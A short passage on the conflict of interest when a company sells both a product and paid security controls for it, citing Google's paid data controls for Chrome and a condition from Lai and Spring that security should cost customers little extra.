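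The conflict of interest is greater when one company sells both the product and its protection, as Google does with its paid data controls for Chrome. Lai and Spring set the condition that security should cost customers little or nothing extra, which would rule out charging for a control that every customer needs. A charge is easier to justify for controls that depend on one customer's data, or for staff who watch that customer's alerts at night.
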